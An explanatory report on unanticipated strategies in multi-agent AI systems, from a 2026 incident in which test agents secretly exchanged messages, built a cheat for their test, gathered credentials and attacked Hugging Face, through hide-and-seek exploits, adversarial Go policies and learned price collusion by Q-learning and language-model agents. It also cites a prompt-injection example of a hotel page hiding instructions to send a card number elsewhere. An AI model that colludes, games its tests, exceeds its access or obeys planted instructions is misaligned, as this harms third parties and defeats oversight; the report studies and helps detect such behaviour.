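# Unanticipated adaptive strategies in multi-agent AI systems and their detection

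## Groups of AI agents and why their behaviour is hard to predict

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of AI agents and intended each to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that roughly 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had instructed them to do either.

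The incident is one case of a wider problem. When several AI systems act in the same environment, they sometimes behave in ways that their developers neither specified nor expected. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, criticises developers for mostly testing their systems one at a time. Such tests can miss behaviour that appears only when systems interact.

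### Basic terms

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, usually through software tools. For example, a travel assistant might search for flights, compare hotels and pay for the bookings. The traveller is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use the word "agent" broadly enough to include the controller of a heating system, while Hammond and colleagues tend to reserve it for more autonomous, goal-directed systems.

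A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone meant them to interact. Two travel assistants that try to book the last room in the same hotel for different families form such a system, even if neither has any record of the other. The press often writes of a "swarm", which CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* defines as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal. This narrower definition excludes the two travel assistants because they share no goal.

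Part of many agents' behaviour comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. For example, a program that runs the heating in a house might earn reward for a low bill. Over some weeks, it would try different schedules and drift towards the cheaper ones. If it ended up leaving the house unheated in January, this would be reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

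Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or that their principals have not authorised. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road collude explicitly if their owners fix a price by telephone. They collude tacitly if each has learned that the other will match any price cut within the hour, so neither cuts. Lawyers and economists commonly distinguish explicit from tacit collusion by whether the parties communicate. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI, because two agents' choices can become coordinated through a common cause, such as shared training, without any message between them.

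An unanticipated adaptive strategy is a behaviour that agents adopt because it serves their goals in the circumstances, but that their designers neither specified nor expected. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant would be a nuisance, but if everyone had one, the restaurants would fill up with bookings that would mostly be cancelled, and nobody could find a table.

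### What "unanticipated" can mean

Arguments about incidents often depend on how strictly people define "unanticipated". In the weakest sense, it describes any behaviour the designer did not specify. That includes nearly everything an RL-trained agent does, even behaviour the designer hoped for, because the designer sets the reward but not how the agent obtains it. The strongest sense requires that nobody predicted the behaviour at all, which is very hard to establish because someone may have written the prediction down somewhere. There are also intermediate cases, in which people predict a behaviour in general but miss the particular case, much as an insurer knows that some houses in a city will burn next year without knowing which.

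The July incident is best described as partly anticipated. Hammond and colleagues had warned in February 2025 that groups of agents could collude and develop dangerous capabilities or goals that belong to no individual agent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June survey of 272 experts, one participant expected millions of autonomous agents to produce behaviour "we never foresaw or intended". Neither warning specified where or how this would happen. The details still surprised specialists, including Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, who wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* for Planned Obsolescence. Whether a behaviour was anticipated also depends on whose knowledge is considered. A team inside OpenAI had watched an agent use an improvised message board in late May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a security incident in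 early July did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

These distinctions matter in practice because a designer can forbid a specific trick only after somebody has thought of it, whereas a general expectation that agents will look for ways to communicate justifies monitoring every resource they share. It also helps to distinguish "unexpected" from "unintended" behaviour, which Darius and colleagues group together as negative behaviour, because a designer can expect behaviour without intending it, just as a shopkeeper expects some theft.

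### Why a test of one agent may not predict a group

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional. It calls a property compositional if a system has the property whenever every agent in the system has it. Being made of wood is compositional, because an object built from wooden parts is wooden, but weighing less than a kilogram is not, because light parts can together weigh more than that. The proof constructs pairs of agents in which each agent is safe on every input but the two together are unsafe.

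A proof of this kind shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are among the agents that companies build. Tests of single agents still provide some information about groups because, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out, every group inherits the failures of its members. An agent that cheats alone will probably cheat in a group too, although the same paper acknowledges that a group can sometimes correct a member's mistake. The claim in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) that collusion, cascading failures and leaks of information "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations" is therefore too strong if it means that such evaluations carry no information. The difficulty is in predicting the behaviour that the group adds, which can arise through at least four mechanisms.

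Groups of AI agents are hard to predict partly because each agent's environment contains other agents that respond to it. Hammond and colleagues describe how two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million in 2011 by reacting to each other. Programs need no intelligence to do this. If, to use invented figures, one program always sets its price 1% below its rival's and the other always sets its price 25% above, each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, and a $50 book passes $24 million after a little over sixty rounds. A tester who ran either program against a fixed-price rival would have found nothing wrong.

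Those programs followed fixed rules. Agents that learn are even harder to predict, because each one's improvement changes the problem the others are solving. Q-learning, a standard RL method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action leads to, reaches the best possible policy under modest conditions when one agent learns alone. Hammond and colleagues note that the same method can cycle without ever settling when several agents with partly conflicting interests use it. Experiments also support the idea that interaction alone can cause failures. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports simulations in 15 scenarios that kept the agents' roles, instructions and goals fixed and varied only such things as who could talk to whom, who appeared to hold authority, and how incentives were structured. Within those simulations, at least, any difference in outcome between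 conditions has to come from the interaction.

Agents can also share what they discover. On the July message board, Greenblatt (2026) reports, agents had developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. Sharing gives rare discoveries an importance out of proportion to their rarity, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a forbidden shortcut, independently of the others. The chance that a given agent misses it is 0.999, and the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,200 times. So the chance that at least one agent finds it is

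1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70.

If each of the 1,200 agents has a 0.001 chance of finding the shortcut, an average of 1.2 agents will find it. If the agents cannot communicate, only about one of them uses it. If they can, all 1,200 can use it as soon as one has found it. Communication therefore raises the average number of agents able to use the shortcut from 1.2 to about 840, including the 30% of runs in which no agent finds it. Testing one agent beforehand would give little warning. A tester who ran it a hundred times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the shortcut, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

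The calculation assumes that agents succeed or fail independently of one another, which probably doesn't hold for copies of one model given the same task. If all 1,200 behaved identically, they would all find the shortcut or all miss it, and the chance that any of them found it would drop from 70% to 0.1%. The average number of finders would still be 1.2, because in one run out of a thousand every agent would find the shortcut at once, without needing to communicate. If the agents fell into twelve batches of a hundred identical copies, the chance of a discovery would be about 1.2%. Communication during the search raises the chance, since agents that divide the work waste fewer attempts on the same dead ends. A hint that doubled each agent's chance to 0.2% would raise the 70% to 91%. Real groups combine these effects in unknown proportions, so the 70% figure is an illustration of the mechanism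 and not an estimate for July.

Similarity between agents causes a separate problem when they are supposed to check one another. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it, so Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models and share their weaknesses. They give no measured rate for how often such agents fail together. But if five reviewers each miss a given fault 10% of the time, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, and once in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot. Interaction can then reinforce the shared mistake. *TrinityGuard* (2026) describes "group hallucination", in which agents confirm one another's inventions until several sources seem to support a falsehood.

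A group may also have abilities or goals that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues give the example of termites, which can build a mound only as a colony. Their AI example combines three narrow tools, one each for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals. Together, the tools can design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a group only when doing so helps predict the group's behaviour, and in early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among agents built on large language models.

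In July 2026, a group of AI agents may well have achieved more than a single agent could. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, and OpenAI observed some agents setting aside their own tasks to acquire access and credentials for the collective. Both findings come from reading records after the fact. Nobody has published a comparison run in which equally capable agents with the same resources could not communicate, so the size of the group's contribution remains a matter of judgement. Some of what happened did not require a group. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) distinguishes behaviour that arises between one agent and its tools from behaviour that arises between agents, and looking up test answers online is the first kind.

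### What different tests measure

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is how often it does it when free to. A locksmith, for example, can open the neighbours' front door but may have no inclination to. The two can develop together. Hammond and colleagues, who use the term "dispositions", suggest that an agent might become more deceptive only once it can deceive reliably. The 0.1% in the calculation above combines capability and propensity. For example, one in a hundred agents might look for a forbidden shortcut, and one in ten of those might succeed. Once word of a shortcut spreads among agents, skill at searching hardly matters, and the number that use it depends almost entirely on how many are willing.

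According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the July tests without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability. The tests also revealed a propensity, since agents attacked an outside company when the task did not call for it. But the test conditions were unusual, so the share of agents that joined in cannot simply be assumed to hold for products that run with their safeguards on.

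Evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring provide different kinds of evidence about how an AI system behaves. An evaluation might give the travel assistant 500 set trips to book under fixed conditions and count the correct bookings. The resulting success rate applies to similar trips. In red-teaming, people try to provoke a failure, for instance with a fake hotel page containing hidden instructions to send the traveller's card number elsewhere. A successful attempt proves that the failure is possible but gives little idea of how often it would occur in ordinary use. Monitoring tracks the assistant's actions while it serves real customers. It catches behaviour that no tester thought of, but only after the behaviour has begun.

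*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together with their infrastructure, arranged as they will be in use, and letting them interact over many rounds in a closed environment. Failures that arise from interaction take time to appear and spread, and scoring one model's answers to a set of questions generally cannot reveal them. The advice is sound but expensive to follow, and it assumes that someone knows which agents make up the system. In July, OpenAI believed that it was running tens of thousands of separate agents, so its plan did not include a group to test.

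## Strategies learned in simulated games and markets, 2019 to 2022

Before agents built on language models became common, researchers studied unanticipated strategies in simulated games and markets. These experiments were easier to interpret than the July 2026 tests because the researchers knew which agents belonged to the group, could record every move and could rerun a situation repeatedly. The agents still found strategies that surprised the simulations' designers.

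### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls, two movable ramps and three to nine boxes. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock it in place, after which only its own team could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move during the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. The reward did not depend on touching boxes or ramps.

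At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build a fort by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. Within another 10 million, the hiders learned to use the preparation time to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

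Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box across the arena to the fort. This "box surfing" worked because the movement action applied a force to an agent even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

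Competition produced this sequence because each team's solution changed the other team's problem. Chasing works against hiders in the open, but a seeker that can only chase can't reach hiders inside a fort, so training starts to favour any accidental move that gets a seeker over a wall. Researchers call a series of problems that competitors create for one another an autocurriculum. The method appeals to researchers because they don't have to write the problems themselves, but this also means they have no list of what the agents will learn.

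Quanta Magazine reported that the team had predicted hiding, chasing and fort-building but not box surfing. OpenAI's own account, *Emergent tool use*, acknowledges that the team did not know its environment supported some of the strategies. Box surfing appeared roughly 270 million games after the ramp defence. Behaviour was stable in between, with no sign of further strategies, and anyone who had stopped training during that time would probably have concluded that the hiders had won.

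The agents also exploited the simulator in other ways. Among the OpenAI examples that Packt Hub lists, hiders exploited contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect food from seekers, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. The hiders instead used the preparation time to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, which the researchers called "completely surprising". To keep the hiders close to the food, the variant also penalised them for going near the arena wall after the preparation phase. When the researchers extended this penalty to the whole game, the hiders stayed in the centre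 and used a long box to push the seekers away. They still learned to trap the seekers, but this took twice as much training.

To detect changes of strategy, the researchers watched games and tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of each the agents had locked by the end of the preparation phase and of the game. Fort-building appeared as a rise in box movement and locking during preparation, and ramp use as a rise in ramp movement afterwards. Box surfing increased box movement only slightly, a change that would be easy to miss without having seen the behaviour. The measurements recorded how far an object moved but not the direction.

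The agents' rewards were a worse guide to their strategies, and someone who monitored only reward could have missed the hiders' new defence against surfing. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a lone hider.

The agents also learned fewer strategies in a simpler arena. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, teams of one to three reached four of the six stages, and single hiders playing single seekers reached only two. Safety testers often simplify an environment to make the results easier to read, so they may miss strategies that agents would learn in a more complex one.

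Baker and colleagues expected that watching agents would become impractical as environments grew, so they proposed another way to measure what agents had learned. They took the trained networks, reset the final layer, and trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these hide-and-seek agents with networks trained from scratch and with networks previously trained with rewards for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting hidden objects. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than the networks trained from scratch but reached the same final reward.

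Capability tests can miss skills that agents have already learned. In the last result, a test of shelter-building did not reveal that the agents had built shelters throughout their training. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were tied to the original game and hard to reuse elsewhere. Agents from the earliest stage, which had not yet learned to use any tool, did about as well as agents from the later stages on the tasks that involved handling objects.

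Baker and colleagues did not expect more than six strategies from the game as built, and they left preventing unwanted exploits to future research. OpenAI still faced that problem in July 2026. By then its agents took hours rather than hundreds of millions of games to develop a cheat, presumably because language models start with extensive general knowledge.

### Adversarial opponents in Go

The hide-and-seek agents trained through self-play, practising against opponents that were learning alongside them. An agent trained this way rarely meets moves that opponents like itself would not make. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, exploited this weakness in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

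Researchers trained a second program, known as an adversarial policy, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It won by exploiting a specific weakness that led KataGo into serious blunders, not by being better at Go in any ordinary sense.

Ordinary play had not revealed the weakness because ordinary opponents have no reason to aim for it. Positions that almost never come up in normal games can come up in nearly every game against an opponent that has learned how to reach them. A program's average results are therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent searching for its mistakes.

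Developing the attack takes many practice games against a target program, but the finished attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Keeping a program private may therefore not protect it. Human experts could also learn the attack and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. Programs from independent developers evidently had a weakness in common, and shared weaknesses of this kind make similar agents poor checks on one another.

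The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the program practises against the attack until it stops losing. Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability persisted in versions of KataGo trained this way. Like the hiders' decision to lock away the ramps, the training countered the attack the defenders had seen but did not guarantee safety from the next variation. Go is also a favourable case for the defender because its rules are fixed and fully known and every game has a clear winner, so a developer can at least tell when an attack has succeeded.

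### Tests with unfamiliar partners

The Go result involves an adversarial opponent, but agents also face unfamiliar agents that are not adversarial. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo et al., 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of tests of whether agents that have learned to interact successfully with one another can also do so with agents they have not encountered before.

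In a hypothetical game, agents fish in a shared lake, and the fish die out if everyone takes too many. A group that trains together may learn restraint, and all its members will then score well. Their scores do not measure whether they would stop a newcomer from emptying the lake, or whether they could join a group with different customs. The agents might have learned only a habit that works because everyone else in the group has it too.

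Melting Pot tests agents in new social situations within a physical setting, or "substrate", that they know from training, such as the lake and its rules. Each test scenario places the agents under test, called the "focal population", with some partners they know and some they do not. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version, explains that because the substrate is familiar, a drop in performance must come from the social situation.

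The first version had about 85 scenarios. Writing that many partners by hand would have taken a lot of work, so Leibo and colleagues trained them with RL. They expected the tests to improve as the field did, because researchers could keep adding the latest agents as new partners. In their view, performing well seems to require understanding trust, generosity, forgiveness and reciprocity, as well as stubbornness and deception.

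Because Melting Pot includes deception, its scores are limited evidence of safety. An agent may do well among strangers by cooperating sensibly or by taking advantage of them, and researchers can tell which only by examining its behaviour. Melting Pot can show that agents have learned habits that suit only their own group, but it tests them only with partners that someone chose to train, so it cannot cover every partner they will meet after release.

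### Price collusion between learning algorithms

Agents that fail with unfamiliar partners can still do very well with a partner they trained with, sometimes at other people's expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether simple pricing programs would learn to keep prices high without being told to and without any way to exchange messages.

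Each program used Q-learning. For every situation s and every price a that it could charge there, it kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the present and future profit that would follow. The situation was simply the pair of prices from the previous period. Each firm could choose among 15 prices, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each period, a program updated the one estimate it had just tested:

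new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q(s′)].

Here s′ is the situation that follows, and best Q(s′) is the highest estimate for any price available in it. The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and the discount factor δ sets how much later profit counts compared with profit now. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If the old estimate is 100, the period's profit is 10 and the best next estimate is 100, the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (10 + 95) = 100.75.

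The programs sometimes picked a price at random, because a program that always charged the price with the highest estimate would never learn about the other prices. The probability of a random pick in period t was e^(−βt). With β at 0.000004, every pick was random at the start, about 67% were random after 100,000 periods, and about 2% after a million.

The programs sold slightly different products in a simulated market. Demand followed a standard formula from economics, the logit model. With the values that Calvano and colleagues used, firm 1's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ were

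q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 2 stands for the quality of each product, the 0.25 for how different the products are, and the final 1 for customers who buy neither. Each unit cost 1 to make, so firm 1's profit was (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The model gives two reference prices. If the firms competed only once, each would charge about 1.47, because at that price neither could gain by changing only its own price. If they acted as a monopolist, they would charge about 1.92.

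Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between these points with an index called the profit gain:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

For example, if competitive profit is 100, monopoly profit is 200 and the firms earn 180, then Δ = (180 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.8. An index of zero means full competition, and one means a perfect cartel. Small positive values mean little in this experiment, because the programs had to choose prices from a list, and rounding the competitive price up to the next one on the list gives an index of about 0.12.

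The researchers ran 1,000 sessions at each combination of settings and let each session continue until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Average profit gains ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the main experiment the average was 0.85, a profit of about 0.32 per firm per period, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly. The programs settled on one shared price in only 28% of sessions. In the others they charged different prices, moved through a repeating cycle of prices, or both.

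Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain through rewards and punishments, so high profits alone do not prove it. Each firm avoids undercutting the others because it expects retaliation. One way to test for collusion is therefore to make retaliation impossible or irrelevant. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, which they need to punish a rival, prices fell close to the competitive level. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, making the programs care much less about the future, the profit gain dropped to 0.16.

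The researchers also tested for the punishment directly. They took a pair of trained programs at their usual high prices and forced one to undercut the other for a single period, at the price that would earn it the most in that period. Then they returned control to the program. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. Counting the later periods, the cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. On average it cost 3–4% of discounted profits.

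The programs' response to price cuts was probably punishment, rather than the drift of any stable system back to its resting point after a disturbance. After a small cut, both programs charged even less than the forced price before recovering, whereas a system that was only returning to rest would have moved back up. Across the settings, the harshness of the rival's response was also strongly correlated with the profit gain (0.76).

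Collusion weakened as the market became more complicated but did not disappear. The profit gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. A firm that entered and left the market at random caused the largest disruption, bringing the gain below 0.60 and making undercutting profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

The forced price cut is a useful detection method because it does not depend on finding a message or an agreement, and these programs left neither. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and a regulator cannot rerun two human managers' past decisions with one price changed. Calvano and colleagues point out that an authority could subpoena firms' pricing programs and test them in a replica of the industry. This would require access to the programs and a replica that resembled the real market closely enough.

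### Learned threats or poor exploration

A program can also charge too much because it has never discovered that a lower price would be more profitable. For example, two cafés might both sell coffee for €5. One owner once tried €4, and the café across the road matched it the next morning. The other has never tried €4 and does not know that it would double her sales. Only the first owner is responding to the threat that a rival will match a price cut.

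According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a later paper by Calvano and colleagues calls collusion "genuine" if a scheme of reward and punishment sustains the high prices, and "spurious" if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable way to undercut each other. Abada and Lambin (2023) attributed the seemingly collusive prices of Q-learning programs to imperfect exploration, not sophistication. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning firms can become locked into high prices through spurious collusion. Den Boer and colleagues examined how Q-learning works internally and argued that it would not easily lead to collusion, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

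Spurious collusion should fade as firms buy better software, because a better program would find the profitable price cut, but genuine collusion would persist and might become more common.

For the original experiment, the evidence favours genuine collusion. The forced price cut almost always lost money, whereas it should have made money if the programs had overlooked a profitable cut. Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best possible reply to each trained program. Both programs were already playing it in about half of the sessions, and the average shortfall in profit was only 0.2%. If poor exploration explained the high prices, prices should have been lower where programs explored more. Instead, the profit gain tended to be highest at settings with extensive exploration, although the pattern reversed at the most extreme settings.

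*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes an analysis in which Q-learning programs that explored enough showed no collusion at all. This result fits both explanations, although it seems to support the critics. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) observes that programs cannot learn to collude against a rival that sets its prices at random, because such a rival does not punish anyone. Constant exploration would therefore end genuine collusion as well as the spurious kind. The forced price cut is better evidence because the two explanations predict different results for it.

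The sceptics have a stronger case about how far the finding extends beyond the simulation. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews several studies in which collusion proved fragile. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that prices became competitive when trained programs met new opponents, and Asker and colleagues found the same when exploration favoured low prices. The review also notes that programs in these simulations can, in effect, explore without losing money before the real game begins. A shop that chose its prices at random for months would lose a lot of money.

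Calvano and colleagues had found part of this fragility when they paired each trained program with one it had not trained with. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its partner. The new pairs then learned to collude again in less than a tenth of the original time, though at a somewhat lower level. Software that a firm trained in private would therefore not collude from the first day, but the training might still help it learn to collude sooner.

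The most obvious practical weakness of the 2020 result was how slowly the programs learned. With exploration in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Profits began to rise well before then, and later research has reduced the problem further. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive prices much faster in the same simulated market, though only in a subset of runs. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) mentions similar results from two other studies. Hettich used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, and Calvano and colleagues, in a follow-up, let firms choose quantities under random demand.

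It remains unclear how much of this applies to the software that firms use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. Researchers have since turned to language models that set prices and, in 2026, to simulated vending businesses whose agents formed cartels.

The 2020 programs probably did learn to threaten each other, in a market that made this unusually easy to learn. High prices in some other simulations probably have a simpler cause, though customers overpay in either case.

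### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but the researchers did not know which stations had adopted it or when. They inferred adoption from the prices by testing for sudden, lasting changes in statistical signs of automated pricing, such as a sharp rise in how often a station changed its price each day. Most of the changes they found occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

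Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because stations do not adopt software at random. A manager who expects a profitable year may be more willing to pay for it, in which case the software did not cause the higher profit. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations adopted the software. This works as long as a headquarters' decision affects a local station's margin only through the software. That assumption is plausible but impossible to prove, since a brand that modernised its pricing might have changed other things in the same year.

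Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted. In an early working paper, Assad and co-authors estimated that margins rose 9% at stations with competitors, and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted. They found no change where only one had adopted.

This pattern is what one would expect if high prices depend on each station's software responding to the other's, as in the simulations. If the software had only helped each station judge its customers better, a station with no competitors should also have gained, as should a lone adopter.

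The study cannot show that the programs learned this by themselves. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article on the same research, raises the possibility that a software supplier acts as a hub for coordination or collusion among the firms that use its product. Two stations with the same supplier might then charge high prices because the supplier designed the product that way, even if their programs had not learned to threaten each other, and the margins would look the same. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need the software itself, so that they could force a price cut and observe the response.

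## Predictions and first tests with language-model agents, 2023 to 2025

The pricing programs of 2020 started with no information about markets and learned slowly, by trial and error. By the end of 2023, researchers were running similar experiments with agents built from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, then train it further to give answers that people find satisfactory. The documents include many accounts of how people bargain, keep promises, form cartels and cheat, so a language-model agent can use this information from its first encounter with a competitor.

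A language-model agent can also negotiate in ordinary English with agents it has never met. A single sentence in its prompt, or text instructions, can change its strategy without further training. Unexpected strategies can therefore appear much faster than they did in hide-and-seek. They are also easier to investigate in one respect, because the agent writes out reasoning that a researcher can read and alter.

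### Price-setting by language models

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language-model agents into almost the same simulated market that earlier researchers had used to study Q-learning. The market again had two firms, a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92, but each run lasted only 300 periods.

In each period, an agent's prompt contained its instructions, its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 periods of history. The history included both firms' prices but only the agent's own sales and profits. The prompt did not include the demand formula. Because a language model keeps no memory between calls, the agent also wrote down its plans and insights, which the researchers copied into its next prompt. The researchers instructed each agent to seek the highest long-run profit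 and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and neither was told that its competitor was software.

The researchers used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because it did best in a preliminary test with a single firm. It found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, while GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1, Claude Instant and Llama 2 never did.

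The main experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first also told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability. The second suggested risky or aggressive options for gathering data and said that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor.

Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the first, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price, which lowers even a cartel's profits because it loses too many sales. With the second, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and profits were about 55% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers asked new agents whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, agents with either prompt answered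 yes in all 20 samples, so the hint about selling more at a lower price does not explain the difference between the two results.

Neither prompt looks like an instruction to collude, so a shop owner could use the first one in good faith. Asking the model about collusion would not help the owner much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

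Q-learning programs had largely stopped colluding when researchers greatly reduced the weight the programs gave to future profits, so Fish and colleagues changed the second prompt to state that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. This remedy also failed. The average price hardly changed, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future made the agents consider it more. The instruction was also weaker than the change to the Q-learning programs. It did not specify how much less a later profit was worth, so an agent that valued next month's profit at 99% of this month's would still be following it.

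### Testing the fear of a price war

The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of the plans' 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and an automatic comparison of meanings classed 221 of these as closer to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt, which had produced the higher prices. But a language model's stated reasons are not always the real causes of its actions.

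Fish and colleagues therefore tested how the agents' written reasoning affected their prices by changing it, a method they call implantation. They reset each finished run to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Repeating this with three such sentences, 42 runs, both agents in each run and 12 periods produced 3,024 new prices. These were on average 0.039 higher than the agents' original prices.

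The researchers erased the insights in both experiments, so erasure alone cannot explain why prices rose in the first but fell by 0.038 in the second, where they implanted sentences about undercutting the competitor. The content of the plans must therefore have made a difference.

The experiment gives good evidence that concern about price wars helps keep prices high, but it does not show how much of the total effect this concern explains. Prices with the second prompt were about 0.22 above the competitive level, several times the effect of an implanted sentence. However, the implantation test measured the change in only one period, and a small change could build up over 300 periods as the agents respond to each other.

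It is less clear that the agents would have carried out a price war. Late in the runs, when one firm's price was 0.10 lower, the other's next price tended to be about 0.01 lower with the first prompt and 0.002 lower with the second. This is consistent with mild punishment, but it is weaker evidence than the forced price cuts in the Q-learning experiments, because the agents chose these prices themselves, so something else could have moved both firms' prices.

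Newer models also charge too much. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first prompt and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way to the monopoly level, further from it than GPT-4's had been with the same prompt. In a follow-up paper, the group found the same tendency to varying degrees in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

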